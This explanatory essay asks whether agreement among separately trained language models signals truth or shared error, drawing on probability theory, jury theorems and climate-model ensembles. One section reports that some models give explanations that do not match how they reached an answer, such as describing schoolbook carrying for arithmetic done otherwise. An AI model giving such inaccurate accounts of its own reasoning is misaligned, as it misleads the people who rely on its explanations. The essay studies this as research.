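# When AI Models Agree: Evidence of Truth or of Shared Error?

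## What it means for models to agree, and why it can be read two ways

Large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, are built by companies and laboratories that mostly work separately. Even so, several models asked the same question will often give the same answer. Many people treat that agreement as a sign that the answer is right, as when a user asks three chatbots about a symptom or a developer has a panel of models grade another model's work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of such panels, describes the intuition that several judges in agreement are better evidence than one, and explains that this depends on the judges making their errors independently. Models made from the same materials may not meet that condition.

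### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, start out random. The network predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make similar predictions more accurate. After weeks or months, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet a useful assistant.

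The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual methods of post-training. Developers train the model further on selected examples, reward it for outputs that people prefer, and reward it for correct results on tasks such as mathematics and code. Rewarding preferred outputs moves models towards what people like to read, whether or not it is true, while rewarding correct results moves them towards the right answer.

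Neural networks operate on numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed list and gives each a number. A common word may be a single token, while a rare word may be split into several. The network receives the numbers but not the spelling. Most leading models then process the tokens with the same network design, the transformer. Its attention mechanism determines which other tokens in the passage matter most for interpreting each one.

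As the text passes through the network, each layer turns it into a new vector, a list of numbers that is the model's representation of the text at that layer. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define a representation as a function $f$ that assigns a vector to every input. Because one model may have more units than another, or the same units in a different order, researchers compare how the models arrange inputs rather than the raw numbers. For example, they can check whether both models place "wolf" nearer to "dog" than to "teapot". Huh and colleagues measure how close a model places two inputs with the inner product $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$. Two representations are alike when their tables of these scores are alike.

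Developers can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation can require little data. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Training the student requires only the teacher's answers, so the teacher's weights can stay secret.

### What "independently trained" guarantees

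Independently trained models come from separate training runs, usually by different developers, but they can be less independent than the term suggests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents statistical tests for whether two models' weights were trained from separate random starting points. If they were, the paper counts the models as independent, even if both learned from the same data or one is a distilled copy of the other. The tests are good at detecting inherited weights. Among 21 open models, they identified all 69 related pairs, and they confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2-70B.

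Such tests need the weights, which the makers of many commercial models keep private, so outsiders can study only those models' behaviour. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the multiple-choice questions both missed. They knew of no public statement connecting the two. A connection seems very likely, but the figure doesn't show what it is.

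### Answers, reasons and representations

Two models can agree in their final answers, in the reasons they write out, or in their internal representations. Agreement in one does not imply agreement in the others.

Models can reach the same answer for different reasons. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), which merges written reasoning from several models into a single graph, includes a case where some lines of reasoning argue directly for the shared answer and others eliminate the alternatives. In another case, the graph contains two separate calculations of the same number. Agreement between separate calculations is better evidence than a plain vote, because a mistake in one would not normally appear in the other. But the reasons behind a shared answer can also contradict each other. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that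 this can happen even among repeated samples from a single model.

A model's stated reasons also may not match what happened inside the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the internal steps the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model says it used the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to find its own way of doing it. If so, five models that all report carrying the 1 have shown that they learned from similar explanations, but not how they add.

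A model's stated reasons can still help predict its answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model had to predict the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the first model's explanation. The explanations closed 11 to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. When the researchers swapped in an explanation from another company's model that had given the same answer, the benefit fell by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. So most of what an explanation reveals about a model could also have come from another model that agreed with it.

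One of their examples shows how far this can mislead. In a driving dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The two companies' models agreed on the answer and the reason, but the reason didn't explain either model's choices.

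With representations the gap is a matter of proof. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed a very simple network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$. An input $x$ has the internal representation $W_1 x$ and produces the output $W_2 W_1 x$. Now multiply the first layer by any invertible matrix $Q$ and the second by its inverse:

$$W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

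The output stays the same for every input, but the representation is now $Q W_1 x$, and if $Q$ stretches the space, it changes which inputs are neighbours. The researchers used this freedom to arrange the internal representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task. Conversely, changing $W_2$ while keeping $W_1$ gives different outputs from identical representations. But networks that must withstand small random disturbances to their weights lose most of this freedom, and their representations have to reflect the task.

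Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, found a related result for a class of models that includes language models. If two models assign exactly the same probabilities to every output, then under a mild condition their representations are the same up to a linear transformation, but if the probabilities are only nearly the same, by the usual measure of closeness, the representations can be far apart.

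Measurements on real models are consistent with this. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 91 pairs of older open models on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Representations scored 0.906 where the two models gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different ones. Pairs of untrained networks with random weights reached 0.864, so a high score can come from shared design before any learning.

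### The two explanations

The first explanation is that models agree because they are right. A factual question has one correct answer and many incorrect ones, so competent models give the same answer, while models that are wrong make different mistakes. If two models each pick a wrong option at random on a ten-option question, they will pick the same one only one time in nine, so a match suggests that both have found the correct answer. Huh and colleagues extend this idea to representations. They hypothesize that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

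The second explanation is that models agree because of something common to how they are made, which can be called a shared artifact. The obvious candidate is training text. Many developers draw on Common Crawl, which Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, describes as a free archive of more than 9.5 petabytes of web data, collected by a small nonprofit since 2008. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares four families of models on the features of writing systems, finds that all four err in the same direction on the same features, and attributes this to web text as the one thing they share. That inference is a little hasty, because the transformer design and post-training on human preferences are also common across the industry. Distillation can also pass a teacher model's mistakes to its students.

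Human preferences matter most on questions that facts can't settle. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that most pairs of models lean the same way on matters of opinion, and attributes this to overlapping training text and similar post-training aims.

The two explanations make different predictions. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree with each other on roughly 64 to 68% of questions, depending on the number of options, which is less than the 80% on which each agrees with the truth. When models agree with one another more than with the truth, something other than the truth is contributing to their agreement. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found this pattern when three models labelled students' errors in 100 items from mathematics tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance and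 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.755 to 0.781 with one another and 0.524 to 0.597 with the human consensus. The natural reading is shared bias, but the human consensus was itself an uncertain standard, because the two human raters had agreed with each other less than the models did before the raters settled their differences.

Both explanations can be true of the same answer. If every model states that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, that is partly because it does and partly because textbooks include this fact. A shared source can pass on truth as easily as error. Ten models that learned a fact from one accurate textbook will all be right, but their agreement is no stronger evidence than the textbook itself. Finding a common source therefore weakens the agreement as evidence but does not refute the answer.

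### A multiplication and a microscope

Suppose five models all give 382,960,542 as the product of 48,317 and 7,926. There are 900 million nine-digit numbers, so unrelated errors would almost never produce the same one. The product is also unlikely to appear in any model's training text. The first explanation, that the models agree because the answer is correct, is therefore much more likely even before a calculator confirms the result.

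The case for reading agreement as evidence of truth is strong here but not conclusive, because arithmetic errors are not random. Models of similar design might all drop the same carry. One could test this by turning off any calculator the models can use, giving them several hundred new multiplications, and comparing their wrong answers. If the wrong answers differ from model to model, then agreement on a product is strong evidence that it is correct. If the models miss the same problems by the same amount, they share a flaw, and their agreement is weaker evidence.

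The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appears in published papers as though it were a known laboratory technique, but no such technique exists. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* suggests that the phrase came from faulty digital processing of a two-column article from 1959, in which "vegetative" stood directly opposite "electron microscopy". Researchers writing for ADM+S, an Australian research centre, gave several models snippets of the original papers to see how they would continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, the models probably picked up the phrase from Common Crawl, which would explain why it appears in models from different companies.

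Polling more models from the same period would only have produced more agreement on the phrase. It is more useful to test a model whose training text lacked it. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the term, which is consistent with later models having learned it from their training text, but both were also much smaller than GPT-3 and might have missed a genuine technique too. A planted falsehood makes a cleaner test. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* reports that in April 2024, chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI treated an invented eye condition, "bixonimania", as real. Because the condition does not exist, the chatbots can only have got it from text, either in training or through a web search when answering.

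If models were trained without any document that mentions bixonimania, their agreement about it should disappear, but competent models should still arrive at the number 382,960,542 even if no training document contained it.

Few real questions are as clear-cut as these two. The evidence on the rest comes from probability theory, the similar case of climate models, measurements of representations, controlled training experiments, and observations of models making errors, giving opinions, voting or learning from their own consensus.

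## How much agreement should raise confidence: the probability

If two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question without seeing each other's work, the chance that the answer is correct depends on how often each model is right and how often they choose the same answer when both are wrong.

### Two models

Let each model be right with probability $p$, and suppose for now that one model's success makes the other's neither more nor less likely. Let $c$ be the probability that the models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They agree on the correct answer with probability $p^2$ and on a wrong one with probability $(1-p)^2c$, so the share of agreements that are correct is

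$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2 c}$$

If two models are each right 70% of the time, and wrong models choose at random on a ten-option question, $c$ is 1/9. The models agree on the right answer 49% of the time and on a wrong one 1% of the time, so 98% of their agreements are correct. If $c$ is instead 0.6, about what Kim and colleagues measured on some benchmarks, the figure falls to 90%, still well above the 70% for one model alone.

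On harder questions, $c$ matters far more. With $p = 0.3$, an answer both models give is right 62% of the time when $c$ is 1/9, but only 23% of the time when $c$ is 0.6. When $c$ is 0.6, a user should therefore trust an answer less after hearing it from two models than from one.

The turning point is easier to find with odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how likely the new evidence is if the answer is right, divided by how likely it is if the answer is wrong. If the first model is right, the second agrees with probability $p$. If the first is wrong, the second agrees only by making the same mistake, with probability $(1-p)c$. Therefore

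$$\text{odds after agreement} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{p}{(1-p)c}$$

In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) derives the same rule for any checker that accepts or rejects answers. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers, divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

Agreement raises confidence when the second factor exceeds 1, which means

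$$c < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is above one half, the right-hand side is above 1, and since $c$ is a probability, agreement always raises confidence. At $p = 0.3$ the threshold is 0.43, and agreement lowers confidence if $c$ is higher than that, as it can be on hard questions with one attractive wrong answer. In a test of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If $c$ is that high, agreement raises confidence only when each model has at least a 47% chance of being right.

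Pure guessing is exactly at the threshold. Two models that guess among ten options have $p = 1/10$ and $c = 1/9$, which equals $p/(1-p)$, so their agreement leaves the probability that their answer is correct at $1/10$. Philosophers know a general form of this result, which Roche summarises in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. Agreement among witnesses makes their story more probable only if each witness has some credibility of their own.

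### When models succeed and fail together

Real models tend to find the same questions hard. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between one model's being right and the other's, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. Each model's overall accuracy is still $p$, so any extra joint successes must come with an equal number of extra joint failures, and both replace cases where only one model was right. The probability that both are right becomes $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$, and the probability that both are wrong becomes $(1-p)^2 + \rho p(1-p)$. The formula turns into

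$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{p^2 + \rho p(1-p)}{p^2 + \rho p(1-p) + c\,[(1-p)^2 + \rho p(1-p)]}$$

| Accuracy $p$ | Same wrong answer $c$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1/9 | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 1/9 | 62% | 73% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 23% | 34% | 42% |

Correlation makes agreement less trustworthy for models that are usually right and more trustworthy for models that are usually wrong. When $\rho$ is 1, the models are either both right or both wrong, so their agreement is informative only because wrong models sometimes give different wrong answers. If $c$ is also 1, the second model always gives the same answer as the first, and confidence stays at $p$.

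*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) extends this to panels of any size. It assumes that questions vary in difficulty and that the models answer independently at any given difficulty, so the correlation comes from the variation in difficulty. For two models, this gives the same probability of joint failure as above, but the effect of correlation grows quickly with the size of the panel. Five models that are each right 70% of the time would all fail together on 0.24% of questions if their errors were independent. With $\rho = 0.4$, Liu's formula gives 7.6%. On a yes-or-no question, where all wrong answers are the same, a unanimous panel of five would be right 98.6% of the time without the correlation and 84.5% with it.

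### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classical argument for trusting a majority. It applies when a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability $p$, greater than one half, of being right. A larger group is then more likely to have a correct majority (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Even a slight bias is enough in a large group. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 independent voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority is correct with probability 0.99999999987.

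Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989) show in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that if the voters' average competence is below one half, the probability that the majority is right tends to zero as the number of voters grows.

With more than two options, voters who are each right less than half the time can still succeed as a group, provided that the correct answer gets more votes than any single wrong one. Models with $p = 0.3$ meet this condition if their errors scatter over nine wrong options, but not if $c = 0.6$. When all the models have the same tendencies, two wrong models can give the same answer 60% of the time only if some wrong answer gets at least 60% of the errors. That answer then gets at least 42% of all votes, against 30% for the correct one, and a larger panel makes it more likely to win.

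In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove a related result for one model's repeated answers to the same question. Agreement can be high and wrong only if the errors concentrate on a single wrong answer. If they divide evenly between two wrong answers, neither can get more than half the votes, so any answer that does must be correct. But measuring how the errors divide requires an answer key.

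### How many votes a panel is worth

A simple calculation shows how much information correlation removes. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one score. The average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If $k$ scores have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]$$

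Setting the two variances equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Nine voters with a correlation of $\rho = 0.385$ are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. That correlation is realistic, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured 0.391 in a panel of nine leading models. As $k$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\rho$, so with $\rho = 0.385$ even a thousand models are equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent voters.

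Statisticians derived results like these for human experts and other sources decades ago. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources carry as much information as fewer independent ones, and describes the upper limits as "remarkably low". *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) reviews similar results for experts who state probabilities.

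The effective number measures lost information, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* cautions against using it to predict how often a majority will be right. That also depends on the pattern of the shared errors. In an old model of dependent voting, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose that the leader and every follower are right 70% of the time, and that each follower copies the leader on 40% of votes and otherwise decides independently. When the leader is wrong, each follower is right only 42% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.7$), so the majority of a large panel will be wrong too, and when the leader is right, the majority will be right. The panel is therefore right 70% of the time, no more often than its leader.

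Yet the correlation between any two followers is only $0.4^2 = 0.16$, which implies up to 6.25 effective votes. Five independent voters with the same individual accuracy would produce a correct majority 84% of the time. A group of models distilled from one popular teacher could behave like these followers, and its average correlation would make its majority look more reliable than it is.

### Common causes

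Dietrich and Spiekermann start their explanation of why independence fails with a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. He held that if two things coincide more often than they would by chance, and neither affects the other, they have a common cause. Once that cause is held fixed, the extra coincidence disappears.

Their example is a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists may not talk to each other, so no vote influences another. But they read the same published figures and rely on the same theories. If the banks' balance sheets look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same mistake. Even the weather can link their votes if it gives them all headaches that affect their judgment.

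Like the ban on talking, separate training runs prevent direct influence: one model's errors can't directly cause another's. But they don't remove causes that act on both. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit the economist Krishna Ladha with some of the most systematic work on this problem. In papers from the 1990s, Ladha showed that shared information typically correlates votes even when voters don't influence each other, and proved versions of the jury theorem that need much less independence than Condorcet's.

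Some agreement is desirable because the truth is itself a common cause. Two good thermometers agree because both respond to the temperature. So models' answers need to be independent only given the truth, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, one model's answer doesn't help predict another's. Their answers about the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" are not independent in this sense, because if one model treats the phrase as real, other models are more likely to accept it too.

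Holding the truth fixed is therefore not enough. Dietrich and Spiekermann propose holding the whole problem fixed, meaning the correct answer and every circumstance that affects more than one voter. For language models, these circumstances would include what the common training text says about the subject and how the question is worded. Only things that differ from run to run, such as the random starting weights and any private data, would still vary. A vote among many models averages out mistakes from these sources, but it can't correct a mistake that the shared material leads most of them to make.

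This repair creates what the encyclopedia calls a tension between independence and competence. Holding more circumstances fixed makes it more plausible that the voters are independent, but less plausible that each is right more than half the time. A model that does well on medical questions in general may be wrong nearly every time on a particular question if its training text is wrong about it.

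### Misleading questions

Suppose 80% of questions are straightforward, and each model answers any one of them correctly with probability 0.9. The other 20% are misleading, so each model answers any one of them correctly with probability 0.1, and nearly all errors are the same wrong answer. The models answer any given question independently of one another.

One model is right 74% of the time ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$). A majority of three is right about 78% of the time, and a majority of nine just under 80%. No larger panel can pass 80%, because adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be right on the straightforward questions but almost certain to be wrong on the misleading ones.

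A panel of 100 models will split about 90 to 10 on both kinds of question, so a user can't tell them apart by the size of the majority. A user who sees such a split should be 80% confident in the majority's answer, whereas someone who applied Condorcet's assumptions would be practically certain. Across the whole set of questions, the correlation between two models is 0.53, all of it due to the mixture of questions, and the number of effective votes can't exceed 1.9.

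Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do better than smaller ones if voters are independent given the problem and face easy problems more often than difficult ones (the condition also compares how easy and how difficult the problems are). But as groups grow, their accuracy approaches the share of easy problems, plus half the share on which each voter is as likely to be right as wrong. Adding voters can't raise that limit. It rises only if voters become competent on problems they used to get wrong, which is why Dietrich and Spiekermann think education and deliberation matter so much in a democracy. For language models, the equivalent would be better training material or access to new evidence.

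Without that tendency towards easy problems, a large group can do worse than one of its members. In another of their examples, half the problems are easy and half are slightly misleading. Each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy problems and 49% of the time on the misleading ones, which again averages 74%. The majority vote of a very large group gets all the easy problems right and all the misleading ones wrong, for an accuracy of 50%.

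Misleading questions also change what we can infer from unanimity. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a panel should disagree if its members are independent. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is almost certainly right, yet at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time. A large panel that rarely disagrees is therefore either answering easy questions or making shared errors, and unanimity alone doesn't show whether its answer is right.

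Suppose that 5% of yes-or-no questions are misleading, so that every model gets them wrong, and that on the rest each model is independently right 70% of the time. When three models all agree, they are right 81% of the time. When ten agree, they are right only 35% of the time, and when twenty agree, 1.5% of the time. All twenty would be right on fewer than one question in a thousand, so when they agree, the question is almost always a misleading one. Real panels are less extreme, because many questions are easy enough for every model to get right. The value of a unanimous vote therefore depends on how common easy questions are compared with misleading ones, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

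## How climate science treats agreement among related models

Decades before language models existed, ecologists and climate scientists had to decide how much weight to give agreement among models. Their models are sets of equations, all containing simplifications that the modellers know to be false, so models may agree because they share a simplification.

### Robustness analysis

Philosophers of science call the search for results that hold across different models robustness analysis. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." If the models lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one simplification.

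One example was the prediction that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. Levins derived it from a model with two kinds of environment and from another with a continuous range. Neither model included genetics, so Levins also tried one that had a gene with two variants, and it gave the same prediction.

Levins also gave an example of misleading agreement. Two quite different models implied that populations with a higher natural growth rate have a smaller average size. One was the standard equation for a population $x$ in an environment that can support $K$ individuals:

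$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{rx(K-x)}{K}$$

The other model described many species of predators and prey. Levins traced the two models' agreement to a shared artifact. The growth rate $r$ is supposed to measure how fast a population grows, but in these models a high $r$ also makes an overcrowded population shrink faster, which may or may not happen in nature. Subtracting a term $px$ for deaths from outside predators can reverse the result. The population then settles at $K(1 - p/r)$, which rises with $r$.

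Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models proves nothing by itself. If at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply must be true. But if they are all false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, what they all imply may be false. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, explains that this is awkward for scientists, who turn to robustness analysis because all their models are idealised, and therefore false.

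Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that models are usually partly true. Each has a core $C$, which all the models share, and a variable part $V_i$, which the modeller adds for convenience or because it holds in some cases. Suppose that $C$ implies the result $R$ when combined with $V_1$, and also when combined with $V_2$, $V_3$ and so on. Then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } V_3 \text{ or } \dots) \Rightarrow R$$

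If the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so $C$ alone implies $R$. Even if they don't, a wider range of them gives more reason to think that $R$ follows from $C$. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the models cover the plausible ways they could be wrong.

This answers the objection only for the parts that vary. An error in $C$ is present in every model, so agreement among the models can't reveal it. Levins accepted this and said that confidence in the core has to come from observation.

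Weisberg illustrates the point with a pesticide that kills both predators and prey. In the simplest model of the two populations, the ratio of average predator numbers to average prey numbers is

$$\rho = \frac{rb}{m}$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $b$ is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring, and $m$ is the predators' death rate. The pesticide lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so $\rho$ falls and the prey gain on their predators. Other results from this model are fragile. For example, its endless regular cycles disappear if the environment can support only a limited number of prey. But $\rho$ still falls in that case, and also when each predator can eat only so much. The conclusion is conditional: if prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, then a general pesticide favours the prey, other things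 being equal. Agreement among the models supports that conditional, but only fieldwork can show whether the condition holds for the insects in a particular orchard.

Philosophers still disagree about whether robustness can confirm a result, as Harris, in *Epistemic value of independent lies*, reports.

### Parker's conditions for climate models

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculates how heat, air and water move between the cells. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers approximate their effects with simplified formulas. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research groups around the world run the same experiments on their own models, and the combined results are called an ensemble.

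Climate scientists have often treated agreement within an ensemble of models as a reason for confidence. Power et al. (2012) mapped future rainfall with 24 models, following a convention of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They shaded areas where at least 66% of the models agreed on whether rainfall would rise or fall, and added dots where at least 90% did. If a fair coin toss decided each model's result, 22 or more of the 24 would agree about once in 28,000 tries. But if the 24 were copies of five distinct models, with one toss for each distinct model, all 24 would agree once in 16 tries.

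In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined whether models' agreement on a prediction shows that the prediction is probably true, justifies much more confidence in it, or makes a claim to have evidence for it more secure.

If all the models in an ensemble make the same prediction, and at least one of them is probably right, then the prediction is probably true. We might expect one to be right if the ensemble were designed to cover enough of what scientists are unsure about, or if it had a good track record. CMIP offers little support for either argument. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, explain that nobody designs these ensembles systematically. Climate scientists call them "ensembles of opportunity" because they contain whatever models are submitted by the centres with enough money and interest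 to take part. There is also no track record yet for predictions about the year 2100.

Agreement among models justifies greater confidence in a prediction only if the models are much more likely to agree when the prediction is true than when it is false, as in Bayes' rule. That is hard to establish when the models may share errors. A claim is secure if it would hold up even if one of its assumptions were false. Agreement makes a claim more secure only if some of the models don't rely on the doubtful assumption.

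Parker found that none of these arguments works for interesting predictions from today's models, and called this "disappointing". This doesn't mean the predictions are wrong. The case for human-caused warming also rests on basic physics and measurements, which don't depend on how many models agree.

Dethier largely accepts this conclusion but makes an exception for hypotheses that exclude one another. If all the models predict 3°C of warming, that fits both a range of 2 to 4°C and a range of 2.5 to 5°C, so their agreement does little to decide between them. Agreement can be more informative when only one of the hypotheses can be true. This is often the case when language models agree, because the options in a multiple-choice question usually exclude one another.

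### Family trees

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, tested how closely climate models are related using only their output. They used control simulations, in which outside influences such as greenhouse gases stay constant, and measured how similarly temperature or rainfall varied across space and time in each pair of models. They then applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar models first, then merges the resulting groups into a single tree. Models from the same institution were strongly similar, as were successive versions of one model and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component.

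Accuracy alone can't easily explain this pattern. If models resembled one another only because they all resembled the Earth, two equally accurate models from the same institution should be no more alike than two from different institutions.

In *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) examined the next generation of models. These matched observations better than the older ones, and the poorest models were gone. But most of the new models were still closely tied to their predecessors, and some groups had exchanged code and ideas, so the models had not become independent.

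Later researchers traced the models' ancestry directly. Boé (2018), as described by Abramowitz and colleagues, counted the components that pairs of models shared, such as ocean or sea-ice code, and found that even one identical component made their results measurably closer. Kuma et al. (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, reconstructed the history of 167 models and sorted them into 12 main families. They focused on atmospheric physics because the treatment of clouds probably contributes most to the uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Stanley (2023), in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, reports that models in the same family tend to give similar estimates of important climate properties.

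### Weighting by accuracy and independence

Once scientists know that some models are near-copies, they can give those models less weight. In a scheme that Knutti and colleagues published in 2017, the weight of model $i$ is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

Here $D_i$ is the model's distance from observations and $S_{ij}$ is its distance from model $j$. The constants $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$ set how quickly the effect of distance fades. The numerator gives more weight to accurate models, and the denominator reduces the weight of models that resemble others. If three models are equally accurate, but two are identical and the third is very different, the identical models each get a quarter of the total weight and the third gets half, so the duplicates together count as one model.

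Good climate models should resemble one another, so similar output doesn't show whether two models are near-copies or are both close to the truth. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that where observations settle how a process works, all models should represent it in the same way. Independence matters only where the evidence leaves room for error.

Comparing the models' errors avoids part of this problem, because an error is a model's value minus the observed one. But observations also vary by chance. If two independent models and the real climate each vary randomly around the same long-term average, with variance $\sigma^2$, each model's error has variance $2\sigma^2$. The observed value enters both errors, which gives them a covariance of $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of 0.5. Independent models would therefore seem to share errors. Similarly, when researchers grade language models with a faulty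 answer key, two models that both give the right answer can appear to have made the same mistake.

Weighting can also make an ensemble worse. Abramowitz and colleagues cite work by Herger and colleagues (2018) in which choosing models for accuracy alone, ignoring dependence, sometimes produced a less accurate average than choosing them at random. They therefore recommend testing any weighting scheme on data not used to set the weights. For most purposes climate scientists have 60 years of good observations or fewer, so they also use "model-as-truth" tests. They remove one model from the ensemble and treat its simulated past as the real one. They then weight the other models to match that past and check whether the weighted ensemble predicts the removed model's future.

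Herger and colleagues found that choosing models by their average temperatures between 1956 and 2013 improved predictions in such tests. Choosing them by their temperature trends over the same years improved the fit to the past but not to the future. A method that passes these tests may still fail in reality, because models that all share a bias predict one another better than they predict the Earth.

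### How the IPCC estimated warming

The models in the IPCC's sixth assessment reproduce past warming well on average, with a mean within 0.2°C of observations for most of the historical period, according to a correction to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021). But some individual models simulated warming outside the assessed range for observed warming. Kuma et al. note that several models' climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is much higher than other evidence supports. Some groups submitted many runs of the same model, so a plain average over runs would have counted those models repeatedly.

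The IPCC instead estimated climate sensitivity from several kinds of evidence, including measured warming since the nineteenth century and reconstructions of ancient climates. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. It projected warming over this century by combining the models' simulations with observed past warming and this assessment of sensitivity. A group of models that run too hot affects such an estimate less than it affects a plain average, however closely the models agree.

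### What carries over to language models

Language models also share components and ancestors, so it makes sense to count families as well as models. Three successive versions of one company's model and a model distilled from it are closer to one vote than to four. As with climate models, if language models from one family give the same wrong answers more often than equally accurate models from different families, the excess must come from how developers made them.

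Both fields also use shared tests to select models. Climate modellers compare their models with the same observations, and Abramowitz and colleagues warn that two models can behave alike in today's climate yet have very different climate sensitivities. Language model developers compare theirs on the same public benchmarks. Similar benchmark scores don't show that the models will agree on other tasks, and a mistake in a popular benchmark can push many developers' models towards the same wrong answer.

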